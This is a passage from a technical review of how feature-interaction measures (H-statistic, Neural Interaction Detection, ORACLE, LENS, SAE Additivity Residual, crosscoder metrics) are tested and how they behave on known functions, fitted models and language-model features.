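One reply is that the question being asked determines the choices. For the weld classifier that Bahr and colleagues studied, engineers can adjust brightness, rotation and tilt separately, and factory conditions determine how much each one varies. If they want to know whether a separate tolerance for each is enough, features that combine them, such as brightness plus tilt, are irrelevant. Another factory with different conditions may get a different interaction share, and both shares can be correct.

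The reply is weaker for features inside a network, because nobody adjusts them separately in ordinary use. Delisle and Tan found that two training runs of an SAE can produce largely different dictionaries. Asking how much a model's concepts interact does not determine which dictionary to use.

Whether features interact can also be ambiguous when some combinations of their values never occur. If two on/off features are never both on, their XOR equals x₁ + x₂ on every input that occurs. Whether they interact then depends on the output when both are on, which is outside the distribution. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* resolves such cases by trying main effects before interactions, but describes the ambiguity as a property of the data that affects any similar method. In one test, main effects reproduced a mushroom classifier's probabilities almost perfectly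 on 8,124 examples. There are about 10¹⁴ possible combinations of feature values, so the classifier could still have strong interactions on combinations that were not tested.

When inputs are correlated, a seemingly precise question may have several answers. For the function x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.5, the interaction share is 0.36 if we want to know how well an additive function could approximate the output on real data, and 1 if we want to know how the function behaves when the features vary independently.

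## Testing the measures where the interactions are known

Two measures can disagree because they answer different questions, but one of them can also simply be wrong. Finding out requires a case where someone already knows which features interact. Published tests of this kind ask three different questions:

| Question | The measure runs on | Answer key | A miss points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the measure recover the interactions of a known function? | The formula | The formula | The measure |
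| Does it recover the interactions that a network has learned? | The network | The network's own interactions | The measure |
| Has the network learned the interactions in the data? | The network | The formula behind the data | The network, if the measure is reliable |

Many experiments train a network on data generated from a formula, apply a measure to the network and compare the result with the formula. If an interaction in the formula is missing from the result, either the measure failed to detect it or the network never learned it.

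### When the network is at fault

Keeping the measure fixed and changing the network can tell these cases apart. Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026) did this in *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, using the function x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆x₇ with slight noise and 20 irrelevant features added. All features were independent and uniform between −1 and 1. They scored each pair of features by its average absolute mixed difference. Nine pairs share a product, so they should rank first.

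In an ordinary network, only three of the nine pairs ranked in the top nine, but all nine did in each of 15 repetitions with a network whose units multiply their inputs. The prediction errors also suggest that the problem was in the ordinary network. Its typical error was 0.135, higher than the roughly 0.11 expected from a network that computed x₁x₂x₃ exactly and ignored the other product. The six missing pairs are probably those in x₄x₅x₆x₇.

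Networks can also learn interactions that the data lack. On Friedman's test function, this time without noise, the one true pair ranked first in every network. But it accounted for 31% of the total interaction strength in the ordinary network, compared with 61% in the multiplying network, although its absolute strength was about the same in both. In the ordinary network, the other 44 pairs were on average only a twentieth as strong as the true pair, but their combined strength was more than twice that of the true pair. A test of rankings would not reveal these extra interactions, but they would badly distort an estimate of total interaction.

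### What each test function can catch

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) uses eight functions of eight features, with each feature uniform between 0 and 1. One function is a weighted sum of single features, so any interaction a measure finds in it is a false positive. Another is the XOR of two features plus half of a third feature, which tests for methods that search for interactions only among features with main effects. Another equals 4x₁x₂ when x₅ is above 0.5 and x₁ otherwise, so a measure that holds x₅ at one value below 0.5 would miss the interaction between x₁ and x₂.

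Products can test whether a measure detects high-order interactions, but the range of the features affects how much of the variance those interactions explain. Oh's function 10x₁x₂x₃ is a single product of three features, but main effects account for 73% of its variance, pairs for 24% and the three-way term for only 3%, because the features average ½ rather than 0. If the features ranged from −1 to 1, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the three-way term would account for all of the variance. The H-statistic's numerator would then be zero for every pair, but the average absolute mixed difference would still be positive.

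To test whether a measure gets the size of an interaction right, we need a function whose Sobol' indices are known exactly, such as the Ishigami function or a polynomial in features that are +1 or −1. A measure that gave every interaction twice its true strength would fail this test, even though it would pass any test of ranking.

Running a measure on the formula itself rules out training as a cause of false alarms. Heiß and colleagues found very few false alarms when they ran SAILS on their formulas with a threshold of 0.05.

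### Scoring a ranking

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-interacting one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. Precision at k is the fraction of the k highest-scoring pairs that interact, where k is usually the number of interacting pairs.

AUROC and precision at k can differ greatly when few pairs interact. Eight features form 28 pairs. If only one pair interacts and a measure ranks it second, the AUROC is 26/27, or 0.96, but the precision at 1 is zero. AUROC therefore gives too high a score for a user who will look only at the top of the list.

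Neither score depends on how large a value the measure gives to pairs that don't interact. Oh therefore reports the largest such value, divided by the standard deviation of the output. If the result is 0.05, a measured interaction of that size could be an error, even if the ranking is perfect.

### An early method that reads the weights

Neural Interaction Detection, which Tsang and colleagues introduced in 2017, scores interactions from a network's weights alone. For each hidden unit in the first layer, it multiplies the smaller of two features' absolute weights by an upper bound on the unit's effect on the output. That bound comes from multiplying the absolute weights of all later layers. The pair's score is the sum of these products over all the first-layer units.

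Because the method uses absolute values, it cannot detect cancellation. The function max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂) always equals x₁ + x₂, so it is additive. But a network that computes it this way has two hidden units, and each adds 1 to the pair's score.

Tsang and colleagues tested the method on ten functions, each of ten features, that combine products with exponentials, logarithms and roots. Its average AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the H-statistic and 0.87 for Additive Groves, which compares tree models with and without a given interaction.

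A second design adds a small separate network for each feature so that the main network does not have to represent main effects. On one function, this raised the AUROC from 0.85 to nearly 1, because the original network had represented main effects partly as spurious interactions. On another function, which contains √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), it lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.70. The separate networks approximated this term as a sum of three curved main effects, so the network barely represented the interaction that was in the data.

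Other measures have since done better. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) compared several measures on the same fitted networks, using these ten functions and two others. Neural Interaction Detection placed 67% of the true pairs in the top 15, Integrated Hessians placed 94%, and the unnormalised numerator of H², computed on a grid, placed 95%.

Gao and Sun also found a problem with the usual answer key for the ten functions. It counts a pair of features as interacting if they share a term in the formula, which gives 104 interacting pairs in total. For 40 of these, the interaction is smaller than 2% of the function's standard deviation, and two of the 40 do not interact at all over the range of the data. Scoring against this key penalizes measures that correctly rank such pairs low.

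### The same measures on a formula and on fitted models

Oh applied several measures first to the formulas and then to models trained on 3,000 noisy samples from them. One of these, Oh's own localized CBFI (case-based feature importance), compares a feature's effect at the input of interest with its effect at a random background input. The difference between the two effects is a mixed difference in which all the other features count as a single feature. A version for pairs replaces only the two features and leaves the rest at their actual values. On data with many features, one can run the single-feature version first and then test pairs only among the features with the strongest interactions.

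Another measure was k-SII, a variant of the Shapley interaction index whose scores add up to the prediction. The table gives the average precision at k over the seven functions that have interactions. The last two columns use one ranking per model, not one per input.

| Model | CBFI, per input | k-SII, per input | CBFI and k-SII, averaged over inputs | H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
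| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boosted trees | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Neural network | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

H² was perfect on the formulas but barely better than chance on the neural networks, where a random ranking would score between 0.04 and 0.11. CBFI and k-SII ranked the true pairs first in the same networks, so the networks had learned the interactions and H² failed to detect them. A test on formulas alone would not have revealed this failure, because irrelevant features have no effect on a formula's output but slightly affect a fitted model's.

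Gao and Sun isolated the cause by removing only the denominator of H². On the same boosted trees, the share of true pairs in the top 15 rose from 0.48 to 0.88. Of the false pairs that H² had placed there, 88% consisted of two irrelevant features.

Even a perfectly measured interaction may not show how the features work together. Suppose two features are independently high or low with equal probability, and removing a feature means averaging over its values. For OR with both features high, the mixed difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. For AND with only the first feature high, it is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. The scores are equal even though each feature makes the other unnecessary in the OR example, while the second feature blocks the first in the AND example. Oh distinguishes such cases with a rule that also checks whether the remaining features can produce the lost effect on their own.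 The rule identified about three quarters of the cases of each kind in fitted models. It worked about as well with Shapley-based scores, so the extra information comes from the rule rather than from CBFI.

### Using the network's own decomposition as the answer key

In *ORACLE*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) freeze a trained network and take the pair terms of its variance decomposition as the correct answer, rather than the formula that generated the training data. Their method divides each feature's range into bins, fits a table of values for each feature and each pair to the network's outputs, and centres each table so that the pair tables contain no main effects. A pair's interaction strength is the typical size of the entries in its table.

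ORACLE ranked the strongest interacting pairs of features more accurately than five Shapley-based methods in networks trained on each of three datasets. The first dataset came from a known polynomial in five features that are each +1 or −1, the second contained measurements of aerofoil noise, and the third came from a robot-arm simulation.

The comparison favours ORACLE because the answer key is the quantity ORACLE estimates. Shapley-based scores average over backgrounds differently, so they can disagree with the key and still be correct by their own definition. The polynomial has only main effects and pair terms, so the definitions agree on it if removed features take random values. The Shapley-based methods' errors on that dataset therefore probably come from limited sampling, different replacement values or the network's deviations from the polynomial. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that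 other settings might narrow the gap.

The answer key can also be wrong. Its pair terms come from averaging the output over inputs that match the kept features. If the features are dependent, this averaging can give a nonzero pair term for an additive network, which has no interactions. This happened for 2x₁ + x₂ when the two features always had the same value.

The ranking score, which has a maximum of 1, also depends on the number of bins. On the aerofoil data, it was 0.98 with five bins per feature but 0.85 with nine, because with nine bins many cells contained little data.

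### Networks whose interactions we can read

In a bilinear layer without biases, each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, (w·x)(v·x). Each output of the layer therefore has the form Σ qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, with qᵢⱼ = qⱼᵢ. The coefficient of x₁x₂ is 2q₁₂. This coefficient and the distribution of the inputs determine every measure of the interaction between x₁ and x₂. Coefficients such as q₁₁ describe the quadratic effects of single features.

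Unlike Neural Interaction Detection, this calculation accounts for cancellation. For example, a unit that computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) uses both features in both factors, but the two x₁x₂ terms cancel, leaving x₁² − x₂², so q₁₂ is zero.

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) checked whether the weights reveal a known rule. They trained a network to recognise images that resemble either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. A single pattern v, which matched the target image, dominated the coefficients qᵢⱼ. Its contribution to the output is proportional to (v·x)², which is large for images that match either v or its negative. This contribution is one curved main effect along the direction v, although it becomes a large set of pair interactions when written in terms of pixels.

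Pearce and colleagues also examined a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. In one layer, an SAE feature that promotes positive words became active mainly when two other kinds of feature were active together, one for negations such as "not" and one that promotes negative words. Neither kind had much effect alone, so the interaction resembles a logical AND. They say they cherry-picked this example.

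Bilinear layers would be useful for testing other measures because a table of pair coefficients gives their interactions, though Pearce and colleagues use these layers to explain networks instead. The table is enough only for a single layer, since two bilinear layers in a row can produce products of four inputs, which pair coefficients cannot represent.

Ordinary networks can be trained on a task that they can't perform perfectly without a particular interaction. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small networks to recognise valid strings of artificial languages until accuracy reached 100%. In one language, the first two symbols must be identical, which for a two-symbol alphabet is XOR with the answer reversed. Another requires correctly matched brackets. For each symbol that depends on another, they ranked all the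 other symbols by their interaction with it and checked how high the correct partner ranked.

Some measures recovered the rules, but only with certain ways of replacing removed symbols. A likely reason is that perfect accuracy guarantees the network's answers only on complete strings. Computing the measures also requires running the network on strings with blank or replaced symbols, where training may not have determined the output.

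### The noise floor

Estimated interactions are rarely zero, even for an additive function. Positive and negative errors cancel on average, but squaring them or taking absolute values makes them all positive. The noise floor is a measure's typical score for pairs that don't interact.

Suppose there are 50 features, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and f = 2x₁ + x₂. Averaging f · xᵢxⱼ over 100 random inputs gives an estimate of the coefficient of the pair xᵢxⱼ. The true coefficient is zero for every pair, but f² averages 5, so each estimate has a variance of 5/100 = 0.05. The squared estimate therefore averages 0.05, or 1% of the output variance. Summed over all 1,225 pairs, the estimated interaction variance is about 12 times the variance of the whole output.

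Running the network on more inputs reduces this error. Multiplying estimates of the coefficient from two separate samples, instead of squaring one estimate, can also remove the bias. The errors in the two estimates are independent, so the product averages to the true squared coefficient, which is zero here. A mixed difference at four fixed points avoids this problem because it is exactly zero for an additive function.

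Neither remedy helps with noise that comes from training. A network fitted to noisy data learns small interactions that are absent from the formula used to generate the data. These interactions are real properties of that network, so extra runs only measure them more precisely.

Training the same kind of model on data from an additive function shows how large these interactions tend to be. In Oh's additive test, the largest k-SII score averaged 0.012 standard deviations of the output for neural networks and 0.042 for forests. The largest CBFI score averaged 0.023 and 0.069. Both measures gave exactly zero on the formula itself. These floors apply only to similar models, since they also depend on the amount of data, the noise and the number of features.

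For real data, Friedman and Popescu retrain the model many times on artificial additive data, which becomes slow when there are many pairs to test. With B retrained models, a p-value based on ranks cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1), and correcting for 1,225 pairs requires very low p-values. Gao and Sun calculate that detecting three interactions would take about 63,000 retrainings, or five days for a model that trains in seven seconds.

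Another option is to add terms for pairs of features to an additive model and keep the pairs that improve its predictions on held-out data. However, a pair term can improve predictions without representing an interaction. Gao and Sun tested one such method, FAST, on a function with three interacting pairs. FAST found all three, but 85% of the pairs it kept were false. Across their tests, many false pairs included a feature with a curved main effect that the additive part had not fully fitted.

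### Interactions that a second model reproduces

Gao and Sun's own method, LENS, trains two models of the same kind on separate data and keeps an interaction only if both have learned it. For each pair of features, it computes each model's partial dependence on a grid of values, then subtracts the row and column averages and adds back the overall average. This leaves a table containing only the interaction. To compare the two models' tables, LENS multiplies them cell by cell, averages the products, and divides by the mean square of the first table. The result is 1 if the second model has exactly the same pattern and near 0 if its pattern is unrelated.

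In French motor insurance data, the interaction between vehicle age and brand was the strongest in the first model, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The interaction between vehicle age and region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it.

Two models of the same kind can make the same small errors, so a reproduced interaction must also exceed 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions and two thresholds that depend on the strength of the pair itself and of pairs in general. Without the 2% floor, LENS kept an average of 403 out of 1,225 pairs in neural networks trained on an additive function. These interactions were typically about 0.16% of the standard deviation.

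The next table compares LENS with other methods on 50 features, over 20 runs. All the methods use boosted trees except FAST, which fits its own additive model. DIAMOND compares each feature with an artificial copy that carries no information about the outcome.

| Method | Additive function: runs with false pairs | Three true pairs: share found | Three true pairs: share of the list that is false |
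|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 10% | 100% | 1% |
| DIAMOND | 90% | 93% | 18% |
| FAST | 30% | 100% | 85% |
| H² with 100 retrained additive-data models | 100% | 100% | 96% |

For H², Gao and Sun replaced rank-based p-values with a normal approximation, because 100 retrainings were too few for any pair to pass.

The 2% floor makes LENS miss weak interactions. On the ten functions from 2017, LENS found 91% of the pairs above the floor with boosted trees and all of them with neural networks, but only 62% and 66%, respectively, of all the pairs in the usual answer key. With a 5% floor, it found 64% and 70% of the pairs above 2%. With a 1% floor, it found all the pairs above 2%, but a third of the runs with boosted trees and 45% of those with neural networks returned false pairs for additive functions.

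Pairs that each fall below the floor can also add up to a large share of the variance. An interaction with a standard deviation of 2% of the output's has only 0.04% of its variance. But if the features are independent and all 1,225 pairs lie just below the floor, together they could account for 49% of the variance, and LENS could still return an empty list.

When features are correlated, it matters whether a measure is meant to describe the formula or the fitted model. In one test, the only true interaction was between two features that each had a noisy copy, with a correlation of 0.9. With boosted trees, LENS returned the true pair and two pairs involving copies in 19 of 20 runs. The extra pairs do not interact in the formula, but both fitted models had learned those interactions. With neural networks, LENS returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs.

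### Comparisons with syntax, idioms and speech

No one knows all the interactions in a language model, but linguists know a lot about which words depend on one another. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) compared this knowledge with interactions in GPT-2, which predicts the next token from those before it, and BERT, which predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides. They removed two tokens separately and together, computed the mixed difference of the model's output, and divided its length by the length of the output for the complete text. They call this the Shapley-Taylor index, but it uses only one background, with all other tokens present, and the full index gives that size the least weight.

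Position had the strongest influence. Tokens interacted more when they were close to each other and to the token the model was predicting. Grammatically linked words also tend to be close together, so a simple correlation between interaction and syntax could be due to distance alone. Singhvi and colleagues therefore compared only pairs with the same distances. Grammatically closer pairs still interacted more strongly wherever the correlation was statistically significant, and the relationship was stronger in BERT.

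Idioms are another useful case, because the meaning of "break a leg" does not follow from its separate words. In BERT, tokens in the same idiom or other fixed expression interacted more than average at every distance. In GPT-2, this happened mainly when the tokens were further from each other and from the predicted token. In a speech model, neighbouring moments of sound interacted more near a boundary between a consonant and a vowel than near one between two consonants. This fits the finding in phonetics that a vowel's sound depends on the consonants next to it.

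These results make it less likely that the measure is picking up only noise, but they can't show that it is accurate. A model might predict text well without combining words as a linguist would, so the measure hasn't necessarily failed if its scores disagree with a linguist's analysis. Scores that agree with the analysis could still be too large or too small.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) makes a similar comparison for features inside a language model. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but learns one dictionary for several layers. The paper grouped 1,536 features into 73 clusters by the strength of their interactions, then tested whether the features in each cluster shared a meaning that GPT-4o could use to identify the correct feature. GPT-4o's average accuracy was 66%. Features with related meanings also tend to be active on the same tokens, so clusters based only on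 joint activity would be a useful comparison.

### From small functions to large networks

A failure on a small function is strong evidence against a measure if other measures find the interaction in the same fitted model. H² failed this way, and there is no reason to expect its problem with weak, irrelevant features to disappear in a network with many more such features.

Success on these tests is weaker evidence. Jumelet and Zuidema found that a measure's performance on artificial languages may not predict its performance on a large language model that judges whether English sentences are grammatical. Kim and colleagues found that ORACLE was less competitive on internal representations of images and text than on tables with a few meaningful columns.

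A large number of features is itself a difficulty. If a measure wrongly reports an interaction in one of every 1,000 non-interacting pairs, it gives about one false pair among 50 features but more than 1,000 among the 1,536 crosscoder features. The amount of computation also grows quickly. With five bins per feature, ORACLE estimates 16 independent numbers for each pair, or almost 5 million for an image of 784 pixels.

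Planting known interactions in real data makes tests more realistic. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) does this with answers that three language models gave when prompted with different personas. It first constructs datasets that keep the real main effects of attributes such as gender identity and sexual orientation but have no interactions. It then shifts the answers for chosen combinations of attributes by a known amount. Researchers can then count both missed interactions and false alarms on data with realistic main effects and noise. But the planted interactions exist only in the altered answers, not in the models, so the test does not show whether a measure can find interactions that a language model has learned.

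A closer test would be to train a large model to respond in a particular way only when two phrases occur together. If the model learned this behaviour, a measure that missed the interaction between the phrases would have failed. False alarms would still be hard to count, because the model's other interactions would be unknown.

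## Interactions between features inside language models

SAE features add together in the activation, but their effects on the output may not add, because the later layers are nonlinear. Suppose two features each add 2 to the input of a later neuron that computes max(0, input − 3). The neuron's output is 0 with either feature alone and 1 with both, so the mixed difference is 1. The normalisation step before each block is also nonlinear. It divides the activation by its size, so adding a strong feature shrinks the contributions of the others.

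Two measures of interactions between features were published in 2026. The SAE Additivity Residual is a fraction of the variance in the model's behaviour, while the crosscoder interaction metric is an absolute amount, computed neuron by neuron.

### The SAE Additivity Residual

Ma and colleagues start from one prompt and one activation, h, at a chosen layer and token. They select the 16 SAE features that are most active there. To keep only a set S of these features, they subtract the contributions of the others:

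h(S) = h − Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the selected features that are not in S

The rest of the activation stays fixed, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features gives back h exactly. They then run the remaining layers and record a number g(S), such as the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one.

There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets. If each feature is kept with probability ½, independently of the others, g has a mean and a variance over these sets. Let a(S) be the best additive approximation, which is a constant plus one score for each feature in S. The residual is

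SAR₁ = mean of [g(S) − a(S)]² / variance of g(S)

SAR₂ is the same fraction after adding a score for each pair of features.

The main theorem identifies this residual with interactions. Because the features are kept independently, g has a Fourier expansion whose terms are uncorrelated. The best additive approximation consists of the mean and the main effects, so the error consists of all the terms of order 2 or higher, and SAR₁ is the interaction share of g. For a set B of features, let Δ_B be the mixed difference over all the features in B, averaged over random choices of the other features. Then

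SAR₁ = Σ (Δ_B² / 4^|B|) / variance of g(S), summed over all sets B of two or more features

In the running example, 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the mixed difference is 4 and the variance is 6, so SAR₁ is (16/16)/6 = 1/6, as before.

Ma and colleagues also prove that SAR₁ limits how badly the additive approximation can misorder sets of features. If the approximation puts two sets in the wrong order, its error on the difference between them is at least as large as the true difference, so it can reverse a large difference only by making a large error. The limit can be loose. In the running example, SAR₁ is 1/6, but the additive approximation puts no two inputs in the wrong order.

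### How accurate the estimate is

Running the model on all 65,536 sets for every prompt would take too long, so Ma and colleagues draw 384 sets per prompt, fit the approximation to 256 of them by least squares, and measure its error on the other 128. This held-out error is the true residual plus a fitting error, because 256 sets do not determine the scores exactly.

The fitting error is small for the additive model, which has 17 coefficients, but not for the pair model, which has 137. If the unexplained part of g behaves like random noise, a least-squares fit of q coefficients to M sets has a held-out error of about M/(M − q) times the true residual. That factor is 1.07 for the additive model and 2.15 for the pair model. The pair residuals that Ma and colleagues report for different values of M, combined over models and tasks, follow this rule closely:

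| Sets used for fitting | Reported pair residual | M/(M − 137) | Reported residual divided by this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.0307 | 6.96 | 0.0044 |
| 192 | 0.0152 | 3.49 | 0.0043 |
| 224 | 0.0110 | 2.57 | 0.0043 |
| 256 | 0.0092 | 2.15 | 0.0043 |

The last column is nearly constant, which suggests that the true residual is about 0.0043, less than half the estimate from 256 sets. Ma and colleagues caution against treating the fitted pair residual as precise. Overestimating the residual makes pairs look less important than they are.

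To check the procedure, they replaced the model's behaviour with a linear function of the modified activation, which cannot contain interactions. Across 11 such controls, the largest median estimate was about 10⁻¹³, which is rounding error, so the estimate has no noise floor for additive functions.

### Small residuals in most tasks

The main experiments test six tasks in each of three language models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B), for a total of 18 settings. The tasks include copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. With activations from layers 21 to 24, the median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so single features accounted for roughly 92% to 98% of the variance.

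Residuals were usually larger in earlier layers. For factual recall in Mistral-7B, SAR₁ was 0.27 at layer 8 and 0.055 at layer 24. One likely reason is that an earlier activation passes through more nonlinear layers before it reaches the output. Llama-3.1 8B was an exception on name copying, where the residual rose from 0.20 at layer 8 to 0.26 at layer 27. Removing only half of each contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, as expected for a smooth function over a smaller range.

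Although the residuals are small, pair scores helped to predict the effects of new sets. Ma and colleagues measured this with rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values of g on the held-out sets. Adding pairs raised average rank fidelity from 0.9782 to 0.9959 and improved it in all 18 settings. They also used each model to choose the held-out set with the highest predicted g. On average, the g of the chosen set fell short of the best by 2.7% of the range of g with the additive model and by 0.5% with the pair model. Replacing the 120 pair scores with 120 randomly chosen three-feature scores made predictions worse in every setting, so the gain did not come just from having more coefficients.

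An SAE with low reconstruction error can still have large interactions between its features. For six SAEs trained on one layer of Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error had almost no correlation with how often the additive model predicted a change in the wrong direction. The correlation between SAR₁ and the frequency of these errors was between 0.27 and 0.43.

### SAE features and rotated features

Rotating the coordinates can create or remove interactions, so these residuals might have little to do with SAE features in particular. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them, using random rotations that leave the sum of all 16 unchanged. The activation is then the same as before when all 16 are kept or all are removed, and differs only when some are kept and others removed.

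The SAE features had a lower median residual in all 18 settings, but the gap varied widely:

| Setting | SAE features | Rotated features | Prompts where the SAE residual was below the median rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, choice of pronoun | 0.0243 | 0.1411 | 98% |
| Gemma-3 4B, recipient's name | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

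The comparison is fair in one important respect, because the rotated features do not disturb the model more on average than the original ones. Over random sets, the activation has the same mean and covariance for every rotation.

However, the gap could arise even if SAE features had no special role in the model. Suppose one of the 16 contributions is much larger than the rest, and the output is a curved function of it. As an SAE feature, this contribution is either kept or removed, and a function of one on/off feature is always a main effect, so the curvature causes no interaction. A rotation spreads the same contribution over many features. Each moves the activation part of the way along the curve, so these features interact. Any set of directions that isolates the largest contributions would have the same advantage as SAE features. Comparing SAE features with principal components, for example,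 would test whether SAE features have a further advantage.

### Why steering looks much less additive

Ma and colleagues also applied the measure to steering, using features from *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025). That method picks the SAE feature in each layer whose strength on generated tokens correlates best with answering correctly. During generation, it adds the feature's direction, multiplied by the feature's average strength on correctly answered questions.

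The experiment used 16 such features, each in a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, between layers 12 and 30. For 1,024 combinations of them, Ma and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They used half the combinations for fitting.

| | Single features | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out residual | 0.6424 | 0.3891 |
| Residual after allowing for fitting error | 0.62 | 0.28 |
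| Rank fidelity | 0.5874 | 0.7790 |

The second row shows each estimate divided by M/(M − q), with M = 512. By this calculation, pairs account for a little over half of the interaction variance, rather than the 39% that the held-out residuals suggest.

Several differences from the earlier experiments could explain the high residual. The method adds steering directions at different layers, so the effect of an early one passes through the layers where later ones are added. It also adds features whether or not the prompt would activate them, which can move activations outside their usual range. But a large part of the interaction may come from measuring accuracy instead of a logit difference.

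An answer is either right or wrong, so accuracy can have interactions even when the logits have none. Suppose several features each raise the logit of the correct answer by the same amount, and that this answer overtakes its closest competitor only when all of them are on. With two features, the interaction share of being correct is one third, as for AND. With four, it is 11/15, or about 0.73. Averaging over questions can raise the share further. If a feature corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, its main effect on accuracy is zero, but its interactions with other features need not cancel.

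The residual also does not measure how much accuracy varied. Cho and colleagues found that steering one feature in every layer of Gemma-2 2B raised MMLU-Pro accuracy only from 30.40% to 30.93%. In Llama-3.1 8B, they tested 31 features on validation questions and kept those that improved on the unsteered model, which left only five for MMLU-Pro. The 16 features in the experiment may therefore have had little effect on accuracy, together or separately.

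| Standard deviation of accuracy over combinations | Typical error of the additive model | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | 0.16 percentage points | 2 |
| 5 percentage points | 4 percentage points | 56 |

Both rows have a residual of 0.64. In the first, the interactions would not matter to anyone using the model, but in the second they could determine which combination to use. Ma and colleagues do not report the standard deviation.

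Results for separate subjects are even harder to interpret, because each subject has only 100 questions and accuracy changes in steps of one percentage point. The first-order residual ranged from 0.22 for engineering to 0.92 for chemistry. In five of the 14 subjects, adding pairs made the held-out residual larger, by up to 21%. Pairs may still have contributed in those subjects, because if they contributed nothing, fitting error alone would be expected to raise the residual by about 32%.

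The estimate for all subjects together is also imprecise. In a second analysis with only 384 combinations, it was 0.78 for 16 features, compared with 0.26 for six. Repeating the experiment with a logit difference, and reporting its variance, would show how much of the interaction comes from counting correct answers.

### A metric from a proof about the model

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* derives a measure of interaction in a different way. A crosscoder gives each feature one strength on a token, uᵥ, but a separate direction at every layer. At each layer, the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, approximates the activation. The paper outlines how one could use this approximation to prove that a model performs well on a set of texts. Running the model on every text already proves this, but the proof is long, and a good explanation of the model should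 make a shorter one possible.

The proof tracks the distance between the real activation and the approximation. If the distance at one layer is at most ε, then at the next layer it is at most

Kε + ‖f(all features) − next approximation‖

where f is the computation between the layers and K is the largest factor by which f can stretch a distance. To avoid computing f for every combination of features, the proof replaces it with a sum of functions of single features, Σ gᵥ(uᵥ). The second term is then at most

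‖f(all features) − Σ gᵥ(uᵥ)‖ + ‖Σ gᵥ(uᵥ) − next approximation‖

With suitable functions gᵥ, the first of these distances is zero whenever f is additive, so the paper treats it as the error due to interactions.

In a feedforward block, each neuron applies ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs. Let pⱼ be the amount that feature j adds to the input of neuron k. The paper chooses the functions gᵥ so that each neuron receives only its dominant feature, the one with the largest absolute contribution on that token. ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so leaving out another feature j changes the neuron's output by at most |pⱼ|. This gives the metric for a dominant feature i and another feature j:

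I(i, j) = |pⱼ| · ‖wₖ‖ / N

Here wₖ is the list of weights from the neuron to the next activation, and N is the average size of activations at that layer.

The complete proof is not yet practical because the errors are too large to give a useful guarantee for a whole model, and the metric covers only feedforward blocks. The paper partially analyzes attention. The score that determines how much one token attends to another contains products of feature strengths, one from each token, multiplied by fixed coefficients. These coefficients measure how strongly pairs of features interact in the score, and in the paper's example one pair's coefficient is much larger than all the others.

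### Does the metric detect interactions?

I(i, j) does not depend on whether the neuron responds additively. The table compares the metric with the mixed difference of a ReLU neuron, with ‖wₖ‖/N set to 1. The bias is a constant that the neuron adds to its input.

| Neuron | Bias | pᵢ | pⱼ | Mixed difference | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always off | −10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
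| On only if both features are present | −3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| On only if feature i is present | 0 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In the first row, the neuron stays in its linear range, so the features' effects add. The metric is still positive because the choice of gᵥ discards feature j, including its main effect. If every ReLU were replaced with a linear function, the metric would stay the same even though all the interactions in these blocks would disappear.

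The metric is still useful as an upper limit on the interaction. Adding feature j changes the neuron's output by an amount between 0 and pⱼ, whether or not feature i is present. The mixed difference is the difference between these two changes, so its size cannot exceed |pⱼ|. A low value of the metric therefore rules out a large interaction between i and j at that neuron, but a high value does not show that there is one.

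The paper also proposes a more precise version that keeps several features per neuron and computes their Shapley-Taylor interactions. For two features, the interaction is

ReLU(pᵢ + pⱼ) − ReLU(pᵢ) − ReLU(pⱼ)

This formula is the mixed difference of a neuron without a bias. The paper drops the bias because it is the same for all features, but the bias determines where the neuron switches on. In the third row of the table, the formula gives 5 − 3 − 2 = 0, so it misses an interaction of 2.

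### What the crosscoder experiments measured

The main experiments used a model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied on average 30% of the total absolute contribution to a neuron's input. Penalizing the other features' contributions during training raised this share to 60% with almost no decline in reconstruction quality. A stronger penalty raised it to 80% but increased the reconstruction loss by 20%.

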